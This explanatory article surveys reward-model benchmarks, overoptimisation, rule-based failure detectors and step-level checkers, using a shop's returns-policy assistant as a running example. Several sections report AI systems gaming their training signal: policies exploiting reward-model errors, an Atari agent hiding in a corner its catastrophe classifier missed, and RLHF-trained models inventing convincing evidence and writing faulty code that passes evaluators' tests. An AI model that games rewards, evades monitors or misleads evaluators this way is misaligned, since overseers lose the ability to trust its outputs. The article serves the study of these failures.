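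Accuracy also depends on whose preferences the model has to predict. OpenAI's models lost only about three points on new raters, but OpenAI had hired those raters for the same task. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences that vary from person to person. It used 2,830 questions from a dataset that records what each asker wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet those wishes and another to avoid them, and 22 reward models had to pick the first without being given the wishes. Gemini 3 Flash itself was the most accurate, scoring between 72 and 76 per cent in each of three subject areas. When it was given the wishes, it scored at least 97.8 per cent. Simply adding the person's earlier questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate.

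Even 76 per cent may overstate how well these models predict individual taste. Ma and colleagues wanted the two answers to differ only in how well they suited the asker, but people also rated the preferred answers more helpful in general, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the others. Simple classifiers trained on part of the benchmark, using only features of style such as sentence length, picked the preferred answer up to 65 per cent of the time.

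### How the benchmarks work

Developers compare reward models on shared benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) established the basic format, in which each case has a request, a better reply and a worse one. Scores on it soon rose above 90 per cent. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Around 70 per cent of its 1,865 requests are previously unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. Most cases have one right reply and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent on those.

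The table gives percentage scores for two systems from 2025. The top one, Skywork-Reward-V2, is a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The other, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a general language model used as a judge.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | What makes a reply right | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | It obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
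| Mathematics | It has the correct answer, which the researchers checked by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | It refuses or helps as the request requires | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| **Average** | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Scores are lower than on the older benchmark partly because a reward model must now rate the correct reply above all three wrong ones. A model that does this for each wrong reply 90 per cent of the time, independently, does it for all three only 73 per cent of the time.

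In the Ties part, one request is to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Published averages don't always include this part. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, omits it because its judges must choose a single best reply. In 2026, Weng and colleagues' best rubric-based judge beat Skywork by one point.

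RM-Bench focuses on subtle errors. Its wrong replies contain deliberately inserted mistakes, and length and formatting vary independently of correctness. WildReward, the 2026 model trained on users' reactions, scored about 14 points lower when style favoured the wrong reply than when it favoured the right one.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with separate parts for preference and correctness. The preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena on replies from 20 language models. Several AI judges combined had the highest accuracy on this part, 68.6 per cent, and the best scalar reward model reached 66.6. PPE also includes Brier scores, but these measure how well a reward model ranks whole language models, so they don't show whether its probabilities for single comparisons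 are right.

For the correctness part, four language models each wrote 32 answers to questions that a program can mark. The researchers dropped most questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. The models made all the errors naturally, so these are more like the errors a reward model sees in training than deliberately inserted errors would be. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct answer in 69 per cent of pairs. On programming tasks, one reward model scored 44 per cent, worse than guessing, and a baseline that judged answers by their length scored 31 per cent. A reward model that has learned from ordinary conversations to prefer longer answers would therefore choose the broken program more often than the working one.

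WildReward scored lower on both parts of PPE in 2026 than the best models had in 2024, though it is much smaller than Athene-RM-70B.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

A benchmark is most useful to a developer if it predicts which reward model will produce the best policy, because training a policy with every candidate is expensive. Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 requests. For each reward model, they then used DPO to train a copy of Llama, pairing the top-scoring reply to each request with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models without knowing which was which.

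Llama had a rating of 1178 before training, and the nine trained versions ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four of them were slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these ratings better than any other measure the team tried, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. PPE's overall correlation with the ratings was 0.77, rising to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. The team suggests that the policy can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. This is plausible, but with only nine reward models and many possible measures, some high correlations would appear by chance.

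Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes *n* replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Across 113 reward models, average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 replies. This task closely resembles the benchmark, since both require choosing from a fixed set of replies.

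The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the policy or trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

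Ma and colleagues found weaker links for both uses. They applied six scalar reward models to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger model judged how well the replies met each person's wishes. The table gives each reward model's benchmark accuracy, averaged over the three subject areas, and the quality of the resulting replies. Before training, the smaller model's replies had an average quality of 0.136.

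| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank by accuracy | Rank, best of 16 | Rank, PPO | Quality after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model, which barely beat guessing, produced the second-best policy. Spearman's correlation between the reward models' accuracy ranking and the ranking of their policies was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. It was lower for two older personalised benchmarks, at 0.09 each for best-of-16 and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. Six reward models are too few to establish Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With only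 six, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each model's accuracy, not for the correlation.

Two of the six policies also ended up worse than the untrained model. The PPO training had no KL penalty, so the policies were not penalised for moving far from the starting model.

### Errors that don't harm training

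Accuracy may predict so little because it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors in a reward barely affect reinforcement learning and others speed it up. Their mathematical model is simple, with one request and a finite list of replies. If the replies share no features, each has its own parameter θ, and training changes it at the rate

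dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the reply's current probability, r(y) is its reward and *V* is the average reward. Even a reply with an above-average reward therefore gains only slowly if it is rare.

Suppose the shop's assistant gives an ideal reply about the kettle 1 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1, and a vague but harmless reply 30 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0.8. The other 69 possible replies are bad, and each has a probability of 1 per cent and a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The ideal reply's parameter grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the vague reply's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The ideal reply's probability falls at first, even though every reward is correct. As the vague reply becomes dominant, the average reward approaches 0.8 and learning nearly stops.

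If the reward model wrongly gave the vague reply −1, the ideal reply would be the only one with an above-average reward, and training would move towards it from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the ideal reply is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effects:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
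| A bad reply gets the highest score | The policy learns the bad reply |
| A common bad reply gets a middling score | The policy can stall on it |
| A reply that isn't the best gets a wrong score below the current average | Little effect, because the reply doesn't become more common |
| A very rare reply gets a wrong score | Little effect, at least for a while |
| A common, mediocre reply gets a low score | Learning can speed up |

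The same mistake can therefore be harmless for one policy and serious for another, depending on which replies each policy tends to give. In one experiment, a language model had to satisfy two constraints, one of which was much easier at the start. It learned only the easy one when it received half the reward for each, but learned both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. Partial rewards worked well when the constraints were about equally hard, and in some other cases only partial rewards worked.

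The researchers turned the theory into a revised accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse replies score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model to stand in for true quality. The revised measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain never reached 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Accuracy was a much worse predictor when measured on RewardBench 2 than when measured on the requests used for training.

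### Overoptimisation

Policies also change during training, so a reward model that works well at the start may not work well later. Overoptimisation means training a policy so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Measuring true quality at every stage would take a huge number of human votes, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the measure of true quality.

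The gold judge compared 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The proxy's score rose throughout, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Two formulas fit the gold score well. Both use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's score to 0:

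best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Their values depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from *n* alone. Let *F* be the share of possible replies that score below a given reply. Choosing the best of *n* multiplies that reply's probability by n·Fⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 replies must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen replies, or ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln F. That average is −1/n, so

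KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For the best of 16 replies, the divergence is ln 16 − 15/16 = 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The corresponding *d* is 1.35.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 replies.

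| Replies per request | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, best-of-16 gets 90 per cent of the possible gain, but increasing *n* to 60,000 lowers the quality of the chosen replies to about that of best-of-4.

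The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats. If β is 0.3 instead, the peak moves to 106 nats. A small error in estimating β can therefore change the predicted peak a lot. PPO used much more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a limit in nats that suits one method may not suit the other.

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores and slower declines. For reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, while α stayed about the same. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion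 and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

These curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold judge. The gold judge is itself a reward model, so the simulation probably leaves out any gap between the judge's scores and what people want. If the judge gave high scores to warm replies that make false promises, a policy could learn to write such replies and its gold score would rise.

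Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, although DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preference for the trained model's replies as its measure of true quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fits the results well. Correcting the training objective for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

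### Why accurate scores fail after selection

Even random errors become a problem when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring replies. Suppose true quality varies between replies with a variance of 1, and the reward model adds random noise with a variance of 0.5, both following a bell curve. The model ranks about 80 per cent of random pairs correctly. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 replies, its score is on average 2.16 above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.44 above. The other 0.72 is noise, because a reply is more likely to come first when noise raises its score.

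This makes the score too high, but it can't be why quality falls, because with noise of this kind a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may nearly always be better among ordinary replies, so a reward model learns to give them higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the model keeps scoring them higher even though the extra length no longer helps.

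A held-out test can easily miss such a fault. Suppose one draft in a thousand from the shop's assistant includes a long quotation from consumer law, and the reward model wrongly scores those drafts above all others. About one comparison in 500 would include such a draft, so the fault could lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 would select one of these drafts for 1.6 per cent of requests, and best-of-1,000 would do so for 63 per cent.

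Reinforcement learning can make the quotation common by repeatedly raising its probability. This is consistent with Shang and colleagues' result about errors on rare replies, because their guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. As training gets longer, a reply must be exponentially rarer at the start for the guarantee to apply.

Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. The models they tested were too weak to do this.

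### What reduces overoptimisation

Collecting fresh labels deals with the cause most directly, because people then judge the replies that optimisation has made common. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by

β · d · ln k.

With β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a peak score of 1.8. This is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same coefficients and that the distances add up, and the researchers didn't test it. There is some experimental support for fresh labels, including Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment and Anthropic's 2022 comparison of old and new batches. Malik and colleagues' 2025 results are also consistent with this. Their reward models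 worked best when they came from the same family as the policy and had been trained on similar requests, but Malik and colleagues didn't compare old labels with new ones.

More labels of the original kind also help, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on both the number of comparisons, *M*, and the KL limit, *K*. They concluded that it grows roughly in proportion to

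√(min(ln M, K)).

*M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* replies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of *k* replies is at most about √(2 ln *k*) standard deviations above average, so the gain from using the comparisons is at most about √(2 ln 2*M*). Raising *M* from 10,000 to 100,000 lifts this limit only from 4.5 to 4.9 standard deviations. However good the data, a KL divergence of *K* nats also limits the gain to √(2*K*). The two limits are equal when *K* = ln 2*M*, so the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and ten times as many would justify about 2.3 more nats.

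They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M explained at least 97 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores when the judge's labels contained no noise, and about 95 per cent or more when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well. The theory treats the quality of each reply as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about replies outside it. Real reward models do generalise to new replies, which may be why the result is more convincing as a description of the trend than as an exact rule for setting the limit. The experiments also involved no human votes or policy training.

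A KL penalty appears to help mainly by stopping the policy sooner. Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same distance from the starting model had the same gold score whether or not training had included a penalty. The penalised policies had higher proxy scores, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result. The two policies that got worse in Ma and colleagues' experiment were trained without a penalty, but there was no matching run with one, so the missing penalty may not have been the cause.

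Stopping early works only if the developer can tell when quality has begun to fall, and the reward model's own score won't show it. The shop would need people who know the returns policy to check samples during training, or a separate test that is never used in the reward. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, chosen by performance on their nine tasks. This is a form of early stopping with a good measure of quality, and it may partly explain why so many of their reward models seemed equally good. A developer who used the final checkpoint might have seen larger differences.

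Ensembles average the scores of several reward models, or take the lowest, so that a reply must score well on all of them. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, and Oprea and Bâra's literature review concludes that they improve robustness but don't remove every weakness. The gain in ordinary accuracy can be small. On PPE's human votes, the best combination of AI judges scored 68.6 per cent and the best single judge 67.7. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but models trained on the same comparisons also share errors. If raters who hadn't seen the returns policy usually chose the warm reply about the kettle, every model in the ensemble would learn to score the reply's false promise highly.

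## Detecting failures in finished outputs

A failure detector is a reactive predictor that estimates whether an output breaks a stated rule. A shop could use one to catch replies that promise refunds its returns policy doesn't allow. To supply the training labels, raters read one output at a time and record whether it breaks the rule. If two drafts both promise the refund, raters label both as failures, whereas a comparison would record only which draft they preferred.

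Absolute labels have their own difficulty, which is that most outputs of a decent system break no rule. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put the cost of labelling in a formula:

C = t × ρ × N,

where *t* is the time a person needs to judge one case, ρ is the number of cases people must look at to find one failure, and *N* is the number of failures the detector needs to learn from. Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's replies breaks the returns policy, a rater needs 30 seconds per reply and the detector needs 120 violations. Reading ordinary replies would take 1,000 hours. If raters instead spent five minutes at a time trying to provoke a violation, and succeeded once in four attempts, they would need 40 hours.

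### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's Sparrow project used this kind of provocation. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for their chatbot, which answered questions with the help of Google Search. Some rules concerned harm, such as bans on threats and stereotypes. Others concerned correctness, such as not claiming to have a body, or helpfulness, such as staying on topic. The underlying model rarely wrote anything harmful unless provoked, so the team had to base the harm rules on likely harms described in earlier research instead of on mistakes it had seen. The team then looked for conversations in which the model caused those harms.

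In a task called adversarial probing, a rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then recorded whether it had. This let the team assign raters to the rules that had too little data. Raters given a specific rule got the chatbot to break it more often than raters looking for harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people thought to try even though their instructions listed it.

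The team also tested whether specific questions produce better labels. Raters held 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot, about half aimed at one rule and half at a general ban on harmful statements. Two other raters then judged each conversation against every rule. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.37 for the general ban and 0.53 when the team merged the answers about specific harms into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of those rules. Specific questions clearly improved agreement, though raters still disagreed often. The general question was still useful, because at least 19 of the 566 conversations that probed it revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

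The detector was a language model with 70 billion parameters. Given a conversation and one rule, it predicted "Yes" or "No" for whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and the probability of "Yes" was its estimate. To judge whether a conversation broke any rule, the team took the highest estimate across the rules. This gave an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained on the same conversations with only a single safe-or-unsafe label. With half the training data, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule-by-rule detector did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. The test set held only about 160 conversations, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

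### Combining rules with preferences

A detector can veto replies, but it can't tell a helpful reply from a useless one that breaks no rule. Glaese and colleagues therefore combined it with a preference reward model. When Sparrow chose among eight drafts, each draft's score was

σ(r − r̄) × (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

Here *r* is the draft's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score on held-out data, and pᵢ is the estimated probability that the draft follows rule *i*. The first factor is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the draft to an average reply. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

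This formula can favour a reply that breaks a rule if people like the reply enough. Suppose the shop has 23 rules, one of which is to follow the returns policy. The warm reply about the cracked kettle scores 1 above the average preference score, and the dry reply scores exactly the average. The detector gives the warm reply a 10 per cent chance of following the returns policy and the dry one 90 per cent, and gives both a 100 per cent chance of following the other 22 rules. The warm reply's score is 0.731 × 0.1^(1/23) = 0.66, and the dry one's is 0.5 × 0.9^(1/23) = 0.50, so the shop would send the false promise. The dry reply would score higher only if the detector put the warm reply's chance of following the policy below about 1 in 7,000. If the returns policy were the only rule, the dry reply would score 0.45 and the warm one 0.07. A shop that considers one rule essential should discard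 replies that break it before ranking the rest.

The team put the preference score and the average rule score on a common scale and used their sum as the reward for reinforcement learning. Training on preferences alone had made the chatbot more popular but also more likely to break rules. Adding rule scores and adversarial conversations brought violations down again, and combining this training with the choice among eight drafts gave the best results. Raters targeted 18 of the rules and got that version to break a rule in 8 per cent of conversations. Violations should be rarer in ordinary use, but the team didn't measure by how much.

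The training didn't help with the five rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes. Web searches often turned up convincing support for medical claims and even for stereotypes. Many of the people who compared replies had never worked with the rules and may have unknowingly favoured replies that broke them. The team had also collected less data on these rules to spare raters distress. The same shortage will recur wherever the failures that most need detecting are unpleasant to provoke and read.

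Some failures show up only across many conversations, so a detector that reads one output at a time can't flag them. A chatbot can obey a rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning raised a chatbot's bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on a test with ambiguous questions about social groups, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always giving the stereotyped answer.

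Developers who used rubrics in 2025 and 2026 kept Sparrow's practice of asking about one criterion at a time, often with criteria written for a single request. A language model now usually gives the verdict, which removes the cost of human labels but also removes human raters' check on whether the verdicts are right.

### Blocking actions and filtering stories

A classifier trained on the same kind of label can stop an action before it takes effect. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched a system learn to play an Atari game and replaced any move that would cause a predefined catastrophe. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on these decisions took over. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, where it was shooting one's own barriers. In Road Runner, where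 the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the classifier cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner classifier had failed because the player found a gap in it. The player could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by struggling through the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames of play, the player learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 frames of training data, and the retrained classifier allowed only a twentieth as many deaths. A system that learns while a detector monitors it in effect searches for the detector's errors, just as a policy finds replies that a reward model overrates.

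The formula for human labelling time also shows why examples for training a detector take longer to collect when the player behaves well. In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per case. Early in training, one case in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about four hours. Once the player had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, catastrophes came only about once in 100,000 cases, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

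Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, built a filter for a language model that continued stories, counting any continuation that introduced a physical injury as a failure. After the filter's ordinary training, contractors wrote injurious passages that it accepted, and the team added these to its training data. A tool suggested word changes that lowered the filter's estimate that a passage was injurious. In one passage that the first version accepted, a character insists that his hand is fine and another exclaims that it is his only one. Training on such examples doubled the time that contractors using the tool needed to find another, from 13 to 26 minutes.

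On ordinary stories the extra training made no clear difference. Every version missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in a test set of 100,033. The team kept misses this low by rejecting any passage with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2 per cent, which also excluded about a quarter of the harmless passages. These extra rejections did little harm in this case, because the story generator could write another sentence and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The test also shows how hard it is to compare very reliable detectors on ordinary data, since the best and worst versions differed by only one miss across about 100,000 labelled passages.

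### Checking each step

A label for a whole output doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark individual steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If one step falls to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25, and the developer can see which step lowered it.

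The team again looked for failures, by showing people solutions that the current checker rated highly but that had reached the wrong final answer. Each of these had to contain a step the checker was wrong about. In a smaller experiment, where the large checker stood in for human labellers, a label on a solution selected this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The full checker picked a correct solution to 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On recent examination questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a checker trained only on final answers. The two checkers had different training data, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions.

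Developers have since automated much of this labelling because it needs so much expert time. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how *MathShepherd* and similar methods have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then label the step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This requires a final answer that a program can check, and the labels can be wrong because a model may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one. *FreePRM* (2025) warns that automatic labels can be noisy enough to make the checker worse.

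Audits in two papers from the autumn of 2026 give some idea of how noisy automatic labels are. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers checked 450 automatic labels by hand and corrected 46, about one in ten. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of systems that search for information before answering, and its researchers' own labels on 50 examples agreed with the model's 84 per cent of the time. A stronger AI model also audited the labels. Its agreement with them was high on answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderate on searches (0.52) and hardly above chance on steps of pure reasoning (0.12). Reasoning steps were only a tenth of those audited, but people started labelling steps largely to find faulty reasoning. *ToolComp* (2025) still uses human annotators, who mark each step a tool-using model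 takes as correct or incorrect and rewrite the incorrect ones before the model continues.

### Failures nobody has defined yet

All these detectors need somebody to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues instead asked people to describe in a sentence how or why a system had gone wrong (*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, 2021). Their main example was an image classifier that detects whether a person is wearing glasses. It was over 99 per cent accurate, but that figure did not show whether the remaining errors had anything in common.

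A single report about an AI system may describe a one-off error, unlike a software bug report, which often leads to a particular line of code. Developers therefore need many similar reports, and then have to test whether the pattern is real. The tool Deblinder grouped similar reports on a map and let developers search for further images to test each suspected weakness. Ten practitioners who tried it found consistent patterns, and collecting more data on those patterns improved the classifier. The practitioners pointed out that the method works only where users can understand the input and see the output. A customer who doesn't know a shop's returns policy won't report a false promise until the shop refuses to honour it.

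Language models could now do some of the sorting. Peng and colleagues' WildReward already uses one to find complaints in users' messages, but it turns each complaint into a grade and discards the explanation, which a developer looking for an unknown weakness would want.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 break the returns policy. A detector catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other replies.

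| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Follows the policy | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged replies, or 1.8 per cent, are violations. The false alarms outnumber them because there are so many good replies to be wrong about. In terms of odds,

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate).

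A flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, but the odds of a violation started at 1 to 999.

This matters for any detector trained on deliberately provoked failures. If half the training conversations broke the rule, the odds before a flag were 1 to 1, and the same flag would mean a 95 per cent chance of a violation. A detector that is well calibrated on probing data will therefore greatly overestimate the chance of a violation in ordinary use. The shop can correct this with a random sample of ordinary replies, but it needs a large one because 1,000 replies would contain about one violation.

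AUC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so it doesn't show this problem. If a detector's scores for good and bad replies follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the table has an AUC of 0.98. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.85, like Sparrow's, would have to flag about 43 per cent of good replies to catch 90 per cent of violations, and roughly one flagged reply in 475 would be a violation.

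In tests of the injury filter, a real system, 2.4 per cent of passages contained an injury, far more than the 0.1 per cent in the shop's example. Yet only about 9 per cent of the passages the filter rejected contained one.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged replies. Staff would find 90 of the 100 violations by reading the 5,085 flagged replies, about a twentieth of the total. Blocking those replies automatically would delay 4,995 customers whose replies contained no violation. For half of the flags to be correct at this detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent.

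### Whether raters notice failures

The calculation so far assumes that people label violations correctly. If raters notice only 40 of the 100 violations, a detector that finds 90 per cent of those may find only 36 in total. Its measured detection rate will still be 90 per cent, because the test labels come from the same raters.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human preferences can make this worse. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs on tasks the model failed both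 before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Approved before (%) | Approved after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each program | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it invented were more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote for them, whereas faulty programs from before training tended to fail the first test. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain why they approved more of them.

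Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they did not use human feedback directly in the programming reward. They rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few easy tests themselves, and this reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as evaluators agreed with one another. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. The original reward was therefore at fault, because it missed the same errors that evaluators missed.

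The time limit probably enlarged the effect on reading questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. With unlimited time, they might have caught many of the errors. But professional raters also hurry, and visitors to Chatbot Arena have no reason to check anything.

The result weakens the case for the most direct remedy for overoptimisation, which is to have people label fresh outputs from the trained policy, because fresh labels correct a reward model only where raters can see what is wrong. Detectors that don't depend on raters may not catch the errors raters miss either. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activations, and it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. A similar detector had achieved an AUC of 0.993 on a model that researchers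 had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

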